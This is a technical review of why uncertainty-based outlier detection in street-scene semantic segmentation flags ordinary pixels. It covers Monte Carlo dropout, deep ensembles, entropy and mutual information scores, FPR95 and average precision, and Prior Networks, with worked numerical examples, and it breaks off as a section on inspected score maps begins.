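# False-positive outlier detections from uncertainty estimates in driving scenes

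## Finding unknown objects in street images with uncertainty scores

Semantic segmentation assigns a class label to every pixel of an image. In a street scene, the classes include road, building, vegetation, person and car, and a self-driving system can use the labelled image to work out where the vehicle may go and what is in its way. A neural network can segment the classes in its training data well, but it has no label for other things that appear on roads, such as a lost crate, a sleigh or a stray animal.

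Outlier detection tries to find pixels or objects that belong to none of the classes a network learned. Papers also call these outliers "anomalies" or "out-of-distribution objects". Pixels that belong to a learned class are called in-distribution. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have tried to find outliers by measuring how uncertain the network's output is at each pixel and flagging pixels where the uncertainty exceeds a threshold. But uncertainty is also high at many pixels of ordinary road, buildings and vegetation, and each of these that gets flagged is a false positive.

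### Nineteen classes and no "none of these"

*The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) introduced the images from which most street-scene networks learn. The images come from 50 cities, mostly in Germany. Annotators outlined everything in 5,000 of them by hand, spending more than an hour and a half on each. The annotation scheme has 30 classes, but the benchmark drops those that are too rare and evaluates the remaining 19. Annotators labeled regions they could not identify as "void", and both training and evaluation ignore those pixels.

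For each pixel the network computes 19 numbers, f(1) to f(19), one per class. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p(k) = exp f(k) / Σⱼ exp f(j)

The 19 probabilities are positive and add up to one, and the pixel gets the label of the class with the largest probability. There is no class for "none of these", so the pixels of a crate on the road still get one of the 19 labels, such as car, building or road.

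A softmax output can best signal an unknown object by spreading the probability evenly over the 19 classes, about 5% on each, but nothing in the formula forces it to do so. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) shows a tiger in a street that a leading network of the time labels "person" with high confidence. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) had already explained how this can happen. The function f extrapolates outside the range of the training data, and the softmax turns a large value of f into a probability close to one whether or not any data support it. Blum and colleagues also tried training a twentieth output on the void pixels, but the void regions of Cityscapes are only a stand-in for whatever may appear on a road.

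Detection by uncertainty assumes that anomalous regions "should correlate with high uncertainty", an intuition Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) describe in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*. But a correlation is too weak for a working detector. One threshold has to divide the whole image, so nearly all pixels of an unknown object, such as a crate, must score higher than nearly all pixels of the road, hedges and parked cars around it. The familiar pixels can outnumber the crate's by hundreds to one, so if even a small fraction of them score high, most of the detected pixels can be false positives.

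### From several outputs to one score per pixel

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout began as a training technique that switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step to keep the network from fitting the training images too closely. After training, all units are normally on, but Gal and Ghahramani leave dropout running, pass the same input through the network T times and average the T outputs. The outputs differ because each pass uses a different random selection of units. Gal and Ghahramani show mathematically that training with dropout approximates Bayesian inference, which computes a probability distribution over the weight settings that are plausible given the training data. Each pass then amounts to drawing one setting from this distribution.

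Kendall, Badrinarayanan and Cipolla (2015), in *Bayesian SegNet*, applied the method to segmentation, where every pixel has its own set of T outputs. Dropout after every layer made the network learn very slowly, so they used it only in the middle layers. On road scenes, accuracy stopped improving after about 40 passes. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, used 50 passes, while Mukhoti, van Amersfoort and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty for Semantic Segmentation*, used 5.

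The networks in a deep ensemble differ because of how they are trained. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) train M networks of the same design (five by default) on the same full training set, each with its own random starting weights and data order. Every network then processes the image once. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented this as a non-Bayesian method. Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2019) disagree in *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision*. They argue that training from different starting points is likely to produce different solutions that all fit the data, so the M networks also amount to a sample of plausible weight settings. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had themselves remarked that dropout can be seen as an ensemble whose members share parameters.

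Ensembles and repeated dropout passes both multiply the computing time. Mukhoti and colleagues measured 275 milliseconds per image for a single network, 876 for an ensemble of three and 1,577 for five dropout passes, though they had not tuned the code for speed.

From here on the arithmetic is the same for both. Let S be the number of outputs (T passes or M networks), and let pₛ(k) be the probability of class k in output s. The first step averages the outputs:

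m(k) = (1/S) Σₛ pₛ(k)

The second step condenses the outputs into one number. The simplest way is to take the maximum softmax probability, which is the largest of the 19 values m(k), or of the values p(k) if there is only one network. This maximum measures confidence, so the outlier score is one minus the maximum. Kendall and colleagues instead took the variance of each class's probability across the S outputs, then averaged over the classes.

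Predictive entropy is the entropy of the averaged probabilities:

H(m) = −Σₖ m(k) log m(k)

It is zero when one class has all the probability, and with natural logarithms it reaches log 19, about 2.94, when all classes are equally likely. Mutual information subtracts from it the average entropy of the single outputs:

I = H(m) − (1/S) Σₛ H(pₛ)

This quantity cannot be negative, and it is zero whenever all outputs are identical, however undecided each of them is. (Blum and colleagues print the second term with a sign that would add the average entropy, apparently a slip.)

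A toy case with two classes, road and sidewalk, and two outputs makes the differences visible.

| Probability of "road" in the two outputs | One minus maximum of the average | Variance | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.056 | 0 |
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.240 | 0.693 | 0.637 |

With 0.50 and 0.50, both outputs are uncertain, as they might be on a kerb. With 0.99 and 0.01, both are confident but contradict each other. The two pairs have the same average, so they also have the same maximum probability and predictive entropy, but variance and mutual information are higher for the contradictory pair. A clear stretch of road would give the values in the top row. An unknown object would give the same values if every output confidently assigned it the same wrong label, as could happen with the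 tiger, and none of the four scores would then detect it.

Repeating the calculation for every pixel produces a score map, an image that gives each pixel its outlier score.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

The choice between these scores depends on a distinction between two sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty, as Kendall and Gal define it, comes from noise in the observations and remains even if more data is collected. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the model's parameters, which enough data removes.

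The line where road meets pavement is a standard example of aleatoric uncertainty. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) attributes this uncertainty to human annotators, whose mistakes usually lie along such boundaries. When Cordts and colleagues had two annotators label each of 30 Cityscapes images, the labels agreed on 96% of all pixels, and on 98% when void regions were excluded. Roughly one pixel in fifty outside those regions therefore has a disputable label, and a network trained on such labels should be uncertain about those kinds of pixels.

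Kendall and Gal trained networks on a quarter, a half and all of CamVid, a small dataset of road scenes with 367 training images. Their measure of epistemic uncertainty, the variance of the raw class scores across dropout passes, fell from 0.00196 to 0.00166 to 0.00136 as the training set grew. Their measure of aleatoric uncertainty showed no clear trend, going from 0.106 to 0.156 to 0.111.

The formula for mutual information leads to the same grouping of scores, because predictive entropy equals mutual information plus the average entropy of the individual outputs. Mukhoti and colleagues accordingly treat mutual information as the estimate of epistemic uncertainty and predictive entropy as a measure of both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. The average entropy of the individual outputs is then the aleatoric part. Variance across outputs depends only on their disagreement, so it belongs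 with mutual information. The maximum probability of the averaged output mixes both kinds of uncertainty, and with a single network there is no disagreement to measure.

Older papers distinguish the types of uncertainty less carefully. Kendall and Gal introduce the entropy of the averaged output in their section on epistemic uncertainty, although by the decomposition above it also contains the aleatoric part. A map captioned "epistemic uncertainty" may therefore show total uncertainty, so the formula behind it is worth checking.

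An unknown object should produce high epistemic uncertainty. No training image contained it, so weight settings that give similar predictions on the training data need not do so on the object. Kendall and Gal tested this by applying their CamVid network to photographs of indoor rooms. The variance across passes rose from 1.36 to 11.8, and they concluded that epistemic uncertainty identifies data unlike the training set and that aleatoric uncertainty does not. The evidence for the second conclusion is weaker than they suggest, since their aleatoric measure also more than doubled, from 0.111 to 0.264. They also found that the two kinds of uncertainty ranked pixels similarly when each was modeled alone.

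Lakshminarayanan and colleagues ran a similar test with networks trained on handwritten digits. On images of letters, the ensemble's predictive entropy rose as they added networks, whereas Monte Carlo dropout gave some letters entropy close to zero.

The 2016 and 2017 results were encouraging for the assumption, at least for ensembles. But in the first test every pixel of every room was unfamiliar to the network, and in the second each image had a single score. Neither experiment placed one unknown object among thousands of familiar pixels, some of which may have high scores for other reasons.

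### Counting false positives

Applying a threshold to a score map produces alarms, and comparing these with hand-made labels gives four counts. The table below uses invented numbers for one million labelled pixels, of which 3,000 (0.3%) are outliers. The Fishyscapes version of Lost & Found, a set of real photographs of small road hazards, has the same share of outliers. This share is well below the 2% of pixels on which the Cityscapes annotators disagreed.

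| | Outlier pixels | In-distribution pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,850 true positives | 99,700 false positives |
| Not flagged | 150 false negatives | 897,300 true negatives |

At pixel level, a false positive is an in-distribution pixel whose score is above the threshold. Recall is the share of outlier pixels that the method flags, here 2,850 of 3,000, or 95%. Precision is the share of flagged pixels that are outliers, here 2,850 of 102,550, or 2.8%. The false positive rate is the share of in-distribution pixels that the method flags, here 10%. Because in-distribution pixels are so much more common than outlier pixels, this 10% rate produces about 35 false alarms for every correct detection.

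Papers often report two summary figures. FPR95 is the false positive rate at the highest threshold that catches 95% of outlier pixels, so it is 10% in the table. Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall, plotted as the threshold is lowered from the highest score, so it needs no fixed threshold. A perfect score map has an AP of 100%, and a random one has an AP equal to the share of pixels that are outliers.

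AP values from different datasets cannot be compared directly because their chance levels differ. Chance level is 0.3% on the Lost & Found images and about 14% on RoadAnomaly21, for which Chan and colleagues collected photographs with larger objects, including animals and unusual vehicles. Blum and colleagues rank methods by AP because outliers are rare. They also report FPR95 because a safety-critical system has to work at high recall, where the number of false positives matters.

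A method can do well on AP and poorly on FPR95, or the reverse. AP falls most when ordinary pixels get the highest scores. FPR95 depends heavily on the outlier pixels with the lowest scores, because they determine how low the threshold must be. A few unknown objects that the network labels with confidence can therefore cause a high FPR95, even if the scores on road and buildings are normal.

Counting pixels gives large patches more weight than small ones, so Chan and colleagues also count regions. Their default procedure chooses the threshold with the highest harmonic mean of pixel precision and recall, then joins neighbouring flagged pixels into regions. On RoadAnomaly21 it discards regions of fewer than 500 pixels. A remaining region is a false positive if the share of its pixels that lie on a true outlier is at most τ, which they vary from 0.25 to 0.75. At 0.5, true outliers cover no more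 than half of a false-positive region, which is close to the everyday meaning of a false alarm. At 0.25, a region can be 70% ordinary road around a small crate and still not count as a false positive. Each false-positive region counts once, whether it covers 600 pixels or half of the road.

The labels also limit what can count as a false positive, because void pixels are excluded from scoring. In RoadAnomaly21, the void label includes background mountains and street lights. In the companion dataset RoadObstacle21, everything outside the road is void, so a method could flag every building and tree without producing a false positive. False-positive results from that dataset therefore cover only the road surface.

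### New objects and known classes that look different

A crate on the road is unfamiliar to a network because no class covers it. A road under heavy snow still belongs to the class road, but it is unfamiliar to a network trained on Cityscapes because Cordts and colleagues deliberately did not record in heavy rain or snow. This is usually called domain shift, a change in how known classes look between training and use because of weather, camera or country.

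Papers do not always distinguish domain shift from unknown objects. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues use "domain shift" and "out-of-distribution" for the same thing. Gustafsson and colleagues train on computer-generated street images, test on real ones, and call the real ones out-of-domain, though the change is in how known classes look. Chan and colleagues define an anomaly strictly, as an object that fits none of the class definitions in the training data, and mention that some other work would include a car in a novel colour. If a method flags snow, the same score map contains false positives under the strict definition and correct detections under the loose one. The strict definition is appropriate for studying false positives because it depends on whether a class exists for the pixel.

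Some objects are still hard to classify as known or unknown. Chan and colleagues concede that vans and rickshaws are borderline cases of the class car, and they label a region void when a strong domain shift makes it ambiguous. The void regions of Cityscapes are also hard to classify because they appear in the training images, but without a label that counts. The original Lost & Found labels included children and bicycles among the hazards to detect, although Cityscapes has classes for both, so Blum and colleagues removed those sequences for their benchmark.

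Epistemic uncertainty by definition covers both unknown objects and unfamiliar-looking examples of known classes, since missing training data can leave the parameters undetermined for an odd-looking pavement as much as for a crate. The best-known illustration involves a pavement. At the start of their paper, Kendall and Gal show a street scene in which the network fails to segment the footpath, and the epistemic uncertainty is high there while the aleatoric uncertainty is not. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* reprints their maps with the comment that the model has apparently not seen similar pavements before. The high score correctly reflects this gap in the training data, but pavement is one of the classes in CamVid, so every pixel of the footpath flagged as an outlier would be a false positive.

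## Theory: why an ordinary pixel can receive a high uncertainty score

*Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes* (Di Biase, Blum and colleagues, 2021) states the assumption behind detection by uncertainty, which is that anomalous inputs should have higher uncertainty than any training data. A pixel from a known class can break this assumption in four ways: it may lie on a class border, belong to a class that is rare or hard to recognise, look different from the training images, as an unfamiliar pavement does, or have a score that is partly noise. Each raises some scores more than others and puts false positives in different parts of the image. Much of the arithmetic below can be proved, but the claim that real networks behave as it requires is often only plausible.

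### Class borders

Annotators do not draw the line between road and pavement through exactly the same pixels, and the network learns from their disagreement. Suppose that pixels with a certain appearance have the label road in a share q of the training data and the label pavement in the rest. The usual training objective, cross-entropy, charges the network −log of the probability it gave to the annotated class. If the network gives road the probability p, the average charge is

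L(p) = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

The derivative is zero at p = q, so the loss is lowest when the output matches each class's share of the labels. If the labels split evenly between two classes, the best output is 0.5 for each, which gives the maximum entropy for two classes. Training on more images with the same even split would not lower this entropy. This proof applies to an ideal network, which real networks only approximate.

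If every dropout pass or ensemble member reached this ideal, all of them would output 0.5 along the border. Predictive entropy and one minus the maximum probability would be high there, while variance and mutual information would be zero. In practice, the outputs also disagree along the border. Kendall and colleagues used variance, which measures only disagreement, and their maps still showed uncertainty near segment borders in all the dropout arrangements they inspected. One plausible explanation is that each pass draws a fairly sharp line but places it a pixel or two away from the others, so the strip in between is classified as road in some outputs and pavement in others. Di Biase and colleagues write that dropout methods mitigate the border problem because they separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, but judging by Kendall and colleagues' maps, they seem to mitigate it only partly.

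Network design can add to the effect. Many segmentation networks compute their output on a coarse grid, then enlarge it to image size by averaging neighbouring values, a step called bilinear upsampling. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) links this step to blurred borders in maps of the maximum softmax probability. If the step averages class probabilities, a pixel halfway between a grid point with a road probability of 0.99 and one with 0.01 gets 0.50, although the network was confident at both points.

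False positives from this mechanism should form thin lines around roads, cars, people and poles, but these lines can cover many pixels. A Cityscapes image measures 2,048 by 1,024 pixels, or about 2.1 million in total. If the borders in it are 10,000 pixels long in total and the uncertain strip is five pixels wide, the strip covers 50,000 pixels, or 2.4% of the image. That is eight times the share of outlier pixels in the Fishyscapes version of Lost & Found.

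The correction in *Standardized Max Logits* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2021) relies on the same expectation. It replaces the scores in a band along every predicted border with averages of the scores just outside it, working inwards in four rounds. It treats high scores on borders as mistakes, so it could also erase a real obstacle narrower than the band.

### Similar, rare, small and distant classes

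The cross-entropy argument also holds away from borders, wherever two classes look alike. Kendall and colleagues found high uncertainty on cyclists and pedestrians, which are easy to confuse. Distance has a similar effect because a person far down the street covers only a few pixels, which may fit several classes. Kendall and Gal observed high aleatoric uncertainty for distant objects. Such ambiguity raises predictive entropy and lowers the maximum probability, but mutual information stays low as long as all outputs divide the probability among the classes in the same way.

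Rare classes can also raise the disagreement scores, because a few examples leave the weights poorly determined. The clearest illustrations in Kendall and Gal come from networks that estimate depth. These networks had higher epistemic uncertainty on people, who were rare in the training images. On one outdoor dataset with no depth labels beyond 70 metres, epistemic uncertainty was highest in the most distant parts of the scene. Estimating depth is a different task from labelling classes, so these results support the mechanism only by analogy.

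Rarity does not always raise the score, however. Suppose a blurred patch fits a bus and a car equally well, and cars are 19 times as common in the training data. The ideal output is then 0.95 for car and 0.05 for bus, with an entropy of only 0.199, so the model would label a real bus as a car with little uncertainty. Kendall and colleagues trained with class balancing, which gives errors on rare classes more weight. If the weights exactly offset the 19-to-1 imbalance, the ideal output for the same patch becomes 0.5 for each class, and the entropy rises to 0.693. Class balancing could therefore turn the same bus into a false positive.

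Small known objects can also produce disagreement. Galesso, Bravo and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Contextual Diversity for Dense Out-of-Distribution Detection*, attached several output branches to one network, each using a different amount of surrounding context. The branches disagreed on unknown objects, as intended, but in one test image they also disagreed on a small, ordinary street sign, which became a false positive. The example shows that a score based on disagreement can flag a known object, although these branches are neither dropout passes nor separately trained networks.

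Using one threshold for all classes can also flag ordinary pixels. Jung and colleagues found that the typical range of the max logit, the largest of the 19 numbers f(k) before the softmax, depends on the predicted class. An unknown object labelled road can therefore have a higher max logit, and so look more familiar, than a real train. Suppose that the average is 20 for pixels labelled road and 10 for pixels labelled train, with a standard deviation of 2 in both cases. If an unknown object labelled road has a max logit of 14, any raw threshold that flags it also flags a typical train pixel, whose max logit is 10. Jung and colleagues subtract the predicted class's average and divide by its standard deviation, which gives −3 for the object and 0 for the train. They worked with single networks, but averaging several outputs would not obviously remove a difference that all of them share.

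False positives from hard classes should appear as patches the size of whole objects, concentrated in rare classes and towards the horizon.

### Known classes that look different

Domain shift is harder to handle because epistemic uncertainty covers unfamiliar examples of known classes as well as new objects. Every plausible weight setting turns an image into probabilities over the same 19 classes, and the formula for mutual information doesn't depend on whether a suitable class exists. The weight settings can therefore disagree strongly on a snow-covered road as well as on a crate, which belongs to none of the classes.

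Experiments with image classifiers support this. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, trained ensembles on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They compared the variance across ensemble members on new CIFAR10 photographs and on CINIC10, which has the same ten classes but takes photographs from another source. Variance tended to be higher on CINIC10. Because the classes are the same, any alarm on those photographs would be a false positive under the strict definition of an outlier.

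All the scores can rise under domain shift. An unfamiliar surface may spread each output's probability across several classes, which raises the average entropy, and may also make the outputs differ from each other, which raises mutual information. These false positives should cover whole surfaces, such as a stretch of cobblestones or a wet road, and one could contain more pixels than all the border lines together.

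Benchmarks can contain this kind of shift even without snow. Blum and colleagues note that the Lost & Found images come from the same camera setup as Cityscapes but show very different places, such as small residential streets, industrial areas and large parking lots. A high score on parking lot ground may result from that difference.

### Noise from few outputs and from the placement of dropout

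Variance, predictive entropy and mutual information are defined by averages over all plausible weight settings, but a detector estimates them from only a few outputs. Using few outputs does not raise the scores on average. Entropy is concave, so the entropy of an average over S outputs is, in expectation, no higher than the entropy of the long-run average. The estimate of mutual information is therefore too low on average. It also provably cannot exceed log S, which is 0.69 for two outputs, 1.10 for three and 1.61 for five.

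A score computed from only a few outputs varies by chance, so among hundreds of thousands of ordinary pixels, some will land above the threshold. Take a road pixel for which each dropout pass has a 90% chance of giving road a probability of 0.95 and a 10% chance of giving it 0.05. Over many passes, the pixel's mutual information approaches 0.21. With five passes, there is a 59% chance that none gives 0.05, which makes the score zero, and an 8% chance that two or three do, which makes it 0.48. A threshold of 0.4 would therefore flag about 8% of such pixels with five passes, but only about 0.03% with fifty.

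Noise of this kind should produce scattered specks, or blotches if dropout is in a coarse middle layer where one disabled unit affects a whole patch of the image. Running more passes would remove it. With an ensemble of three or five networks, a larger sample requires training more networks, because rerunning the same ones gives the same outputs. Kendall and colleagues found that averaging about six dropout passes was enough to segment more accurately than one pass with all units on. However, this result is about the labels, and the uncertainty score may still vary when the label is stable.

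The position of the dropout layers also affects segmentation accuracy, but its effect on false positives is less clear. Kendall and colleagues compared several arrangements on CamVid, using a small version of their network. Mean overlap between predicted and true segments was 55.8% with dropout in the central layers and 46.8% with dropout only before the final classifier, but the uncertainty maps looked similar. *Sampling-free Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Using Approximated Variance Propagation* (2019) reports that Kendall and colleagues consider the location of dropout irrelevant to the quality of the uncertainty. The evidence for this is a comparison of maps by eye, which could easily miss a difference of a few percent in the number of flagged pixels.

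There is also a reason to expect the position of dropout to matter. If dropout comes only before the final classifier, the earlier layers compute the same features (the internal numbers that describe each part of the image) in every pass. If a crate and a piece of road have identical features at that point, their outputs follow the same distribution, and no number of passes can separate them. Dropout in earlier layers can vary the features, but experiments are needed to show whether it varies the crate's features more than the road's.

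The dropout rate may also influence the scores. Kendall and colleagues fixed it at 50%, while Kendall and Gal used 20% in their street-scene network. A higher rate disables more units, which would plausibly make the predictions vary more between passes at every pixel, including those on clear road.

### Two border pixels and an unknown object

The following example extends the earlier toy case to four outputs and adds an outlier. The two classes are road and pavement, and entropies are in nats (using natural logarithms).

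| Pixel | Probability of road in the four outputs | Predictive entropy | Average entropy of the single outputs | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |
| Undecided border | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Contested border | 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.693 | 0.199 | 0.495 |
| Unknown object | 0.97, 0.97, 0.97, 0.97 | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0 |

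At the undecided border pixel, every output is split evenly between classes. At the contested border pixel, the outputs are confident but place the border in different positions. The unknown object could be a grey box that all four outputs label as road.

With predictive entropy, the threshold must be 0.135 or lower to flag the object. Any such threshold also flags both border pixels, since their entropy is about five times the object's. A threshold of exactly 0.135 does not flag the clear road, but the road's entropy is only slightly lower.

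Mutual information fixes only one of these false alarms. A threshold of 0.3, for instance, no longer flags the undecided border pixel, because its four identical outputs show no disagreement. The contested border pixel remains a false positive, and the detector now misses the object. Lowering the threshold does not help, because the object's score is exactly zero, the same as for clear road, and any threshold low enough to catch it would flag every pixel in the image.

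Both scores do badly in this example because the unknown object gets the same confident label four times. If the outputs had split on the object as they did on the contested border pixel, both scores would have been high, and a detector would have caught the object. It would still have flagged the border pixel, because the two pixels would have had identical outputs. No formula that uses only the outputs at a single pixel could tell them apart.

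### How confident mistakes on outliers create false positives

Di Biase and colleagues distinguish three ways a segmentation network can mislabel an unknown object. It may give the whole object one wrong label, as when it labels a bird as a person. It may split the object into several labels, as when it labels a dog as part person, part vegetation and part terrain. Or it may merge the object with its surroundings, as when it labels boxes as street. They report that softmax entropy is low for the bird and the boxes because the network is overconfident about both.

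Low scores on outliers cause misses at a fixed threshold, but they cause false positives when the detector must reach a fixed recall. Let r be the required recall and c a low score, and suppose that more than a share 1 − r of all outlier pixels score c or less. A threshold above c misses all of those pixels, so its recall is below r. The threshold must therefore be c or lower, and the false positive rate is at least the share of in-distribution pixels that score c or more. FPR95 sets r to 0.95, so low scores on slightly more than 5% of outlier pixels are enough to force the threshold down.

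To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose an image set has one million pixels, of which 3,000 are outliers. The network confidently labels 300 of the outliers as road, with an entropy of 0.135, and the other 2,700 have entropies above 0.5. Of the 997,000 ordinary pixels, 2% have an entropy of at least 0.5 and 12% have an entropy of at least 0.135.

| Threshold | Outlier pixels caught | False positives | Precision |
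|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,700 (90%) | 19,940 | 11.9% |
| 0.135 | 3,000 (100%) | 119,640 | 2.4% |

FPR95 is 12% here. If the network had also been uncertain about the 300 road-labelled pixels, FPR95 would have been at most 2%, even with the scores of all ordinary pixels unchanged. The network's confidence on those 300 pixels therefore causes both the misses at a threshold of 0.5 and the extra 99,700 false positives at 0.135.

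This proof explains why FPR95 can be high even if road and buildings have normal scores. Confident mistakes on outliers lower the threshold, but they lead to false positives only because borders, hard classes, unfamiliar surfaces and noise give many ordinary pixels scores above it.

### Why ensemble members can agree on an unknown object

Disagreement scores rely on the hope that training makes the outputs agree on familiar data but leaves them free to differ elsewhere. Ensemble members start from different random weights, but they learn from the same images, none of which contains the object, and must divide all their probability among the same classes. The training objective rewards correct labels on the training images and has no term that rewards disagreement on other images.

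The members may also learn similar features. Galesso and colleagues point out that a classifier concentrates on features that distinguish the known classes, while detecting unknown objects requires richer ones. Context can also mislead the members in the same way. For example, a segmentation network may label a large animal in the middle of the road as a vehicle because vehicles usually appear there. Mukhoti and colleagues describe an extreme case called feature collapse, where the network maps an unknown input to the same region of feature space as a known class and then labels it with confidence. If this happens in every member for the same object, they can all be wrong together. This is plausible but not guaranteed, because separately trained networks need not collapse the same inputs in the same way.

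Mutual information can also be low on an unknown object when every member is individually undecided, because this limits how much the members can disagree. Predictive entropy cannot exceed log 19, or 2.94, so mutual information cannot exceed 2.94 minus the average entropy of the members. Predictive entropy would easily detect an object with an average entropy of 2.5, but the object's mutual information could be at most 0.44, which is less than that of the contested border pixel.

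Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found this second pattern in image classification. They trained five networks on 200 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and tested them on nine image sets from outside those classes. The average FPR95 was as follows.

| Score | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|
| Entropy of a single network | 62.1% |
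| Predictive entropy of the ensemble | 58.0% |
| Average entropy of the members | 57.5% |
| Mutual information | 78.8% |

Mutual information did much worse than the entropy of a single network. On photographs of plants from the iNaturalist collection, its FPR95 was 90%. Xia and Bouganis attribute this to the high average entropy of the unknown images, which kept the disagreement between the networks low. When they compared unknown and familiar images with the same average entropy, the disagreement was about the same in most cases.

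Abe and colleagues had found a similar result for domain shift. Variance was higher on CINIC10 than on CIFAR10, but the difference almost vanished when they compared images with the same average uncertainty across ensemble members. They report the same for Monte Carlo dropout. If the result carries over to street scenes, a crate pixel and a border pixel with the same average uncertainty would also show about the same disagreement among members, and mutual information would add little to entropy. Both experiments gave each image a single label, so applying the result to segmentation is an assumption.

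Results on ImageNet-O, one of the nine test sets, go against the idea that members always share their confident mistakes. ImageNet-O consists of unknown images chosen because a trained network labelled them with confidence, and mutual information performed best on it. Xia and Bouganis suggest that the members were individually more confident on these images and so could disagree more. These images are the closest match to the unknown object in the worked example, and for many of them the members apparently did not agree on the wrong label.

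An ensemble can improve detection even when disagreement among its members is uninformative. In the table above, predictive entropy has a lower FPR95 for the ensemble than for a single network. Xia and Bouganis explain the gain by treating each network as a separate detector. Different networks wrongly flag or miss different images, and averaging their scores cancels part of these errors. In segmentation, averaging would then remove some false positives but leave those that all members share.

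### The case for distributional uncertainty

Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, argue for a third kind of uncertainty besides data uncertainty (aleatoric) and model uncertainty (epistemic). They call it distributional uncertainty, and it arises when an input does not come from the distribution of the training data. Bayesian methods count it as part of model uncertainty and rely on the outputs to spread out for inputs far from the training data. According to Malinin and Gales, this spread is hard to guarantee because it requires a suitable prior over the weights and a suitable approximation, and both are hard to choose for networks with tens of millions of parameters.

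A Prior Network outputs a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over probability vectors. With two classes it has two parameters. The parameters (50, 50) put nearly all of the distribution close to (0.5, 0.5), which represents high confidence that the classes are evenly matched. The parameters (1, 1) make every division of the probability equally likely, which represents no information about the input. The average is (0.5, 0.5) and the predictive entropy is 0.693 in both cases, but the mutual information between the label and the probability vector is about 0.005 for (50, 50) and 0.193 for (1, 1). An ordinary pixel on the border between two classes should produce parameters like (50, 50), and a pixel on an unfamiliar object, such as a crate, should produce parameters like (1, 1).

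Malinin and Gales first tested the idea on artificial points from three classes. When the classes overlapped heavily, predictive entropy was high both in the overlap and far from all the data. The differential entropy of the Dirichlet distribution, which measures its spread, was high only far from the data. They then trained networks on handwritten digits and used characters from other alphabets as outliers. They measured detection quality as the chance that a random outlier scores higher than a random digit, so guessing gives 50%.

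| Score | Without noise | With strong noise in all images |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy, Monte Carlo dropout | 98.8% | 58.4% |
| Mutual information, Monte Carlo dropout | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| Differential entropy, Prior Network | 100.0% | 99.8% |

The noise made the digits hard to tell apart, as road and pavement are at their border, and predictive entropy became almost useless. Mutual information performed considerably better, as it should if it subtracts ambiguity that all outputs share, although Malinin and Gales conclude that both measures fail under noise.

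The comparison is limited because the Prior Network is trained on examples of outliers, which teach it to produce a flat distribution on them, while the dropout network is trained without any. Blum and colleagues raise this objection and add that the tests used only toy datasets. Their summary of the theory, that epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty are meaningful only for inputs that match the training distribution, is stronger than the 2018 paper's version. Malinin and Gales themselves say that Bayesian methods do capture distributional uncertainty, but implicitly and without a guarantee.

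Chan, Uhlemeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Learning the Unknown in Semantic Segmentation*, reach a related division through information theory. They define an anomaly as an observation with very low probability, and hence with high information, −log p. Since the true label y of a new image x is unknown, they take the expected value, which, up to a constant, is

expected information = entropy of p(y given x) − log p(x)

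Entropy measures how undecided the label is, and −log p(x) measures how rare the image is. If the network confidently labels a crate as road, the entropy is low even if the image is very rare. Chan and colleagues still defend entropy as a suitable score for segmentation. They argue that the total can be large because every pixel contributes its own entropy, and they assume that the probability of the images varies little. They concede that this assumption needs further examination. In practice, they recommend training the network to have high entropy on examples of anomalies, which does not justify using the entropy of a network trained without them.

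The main reply to Malinin and Gales is that disagreement does rise on unfamiliar input in some settings. It rose about ninefold when Kendall and Gal moved their street-scene network indoors. Their depth networks showed a smaller increase. For one trained on the full outdoor dataset, the variance across passes rose from 2.78 on outdoor images to 4.87 on indoor ones. Without noise, the mutual information of dropout also separated the digits from foreign characters almost perfectly. But when Malinin and Gales trained on CIFAR10 and used photographs of house numbers as outliers, mutual information reached 83.7%, below the 90.6% reached by the entropy of the same dropout network.

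The depth results also show why higher average variance on unfamiliar scenes is not enough to detect outliers. A network trained on only a quarter of the outdoor images had a variance of 7.73 on familiar outdoor scenes, while the fully trained network had 4.87 on unfamiliar indoor ones. Each network had more variance indoors than outdoors, but comparing the two shows that sparse training data can raise disagreement on known content as much as a change of scene does. Within a single street image, a common class such as road may have thousands of training examples and a rare one only a few. To work as a detector, disagreement has to be higher on the crate than on the rare class, the contested border and the unfamiliar pavement in the same picture. Neither the definition of epistemic uncertainty nor a higher average on unfamiliar datasets guarantees that.

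## Inspected score maps: where the claim of many false positives comes from

Several papers report that uncertainty scores flag ordinary scenery. In their review of earlier work, Di Biase and colleagues write that Bayesian networks with Monte Carlo dropout reduce the border problem but still produce many false positives, and that the uncertain areas don't always match the real anomalies. They cite one source for this and don't test it themselves.

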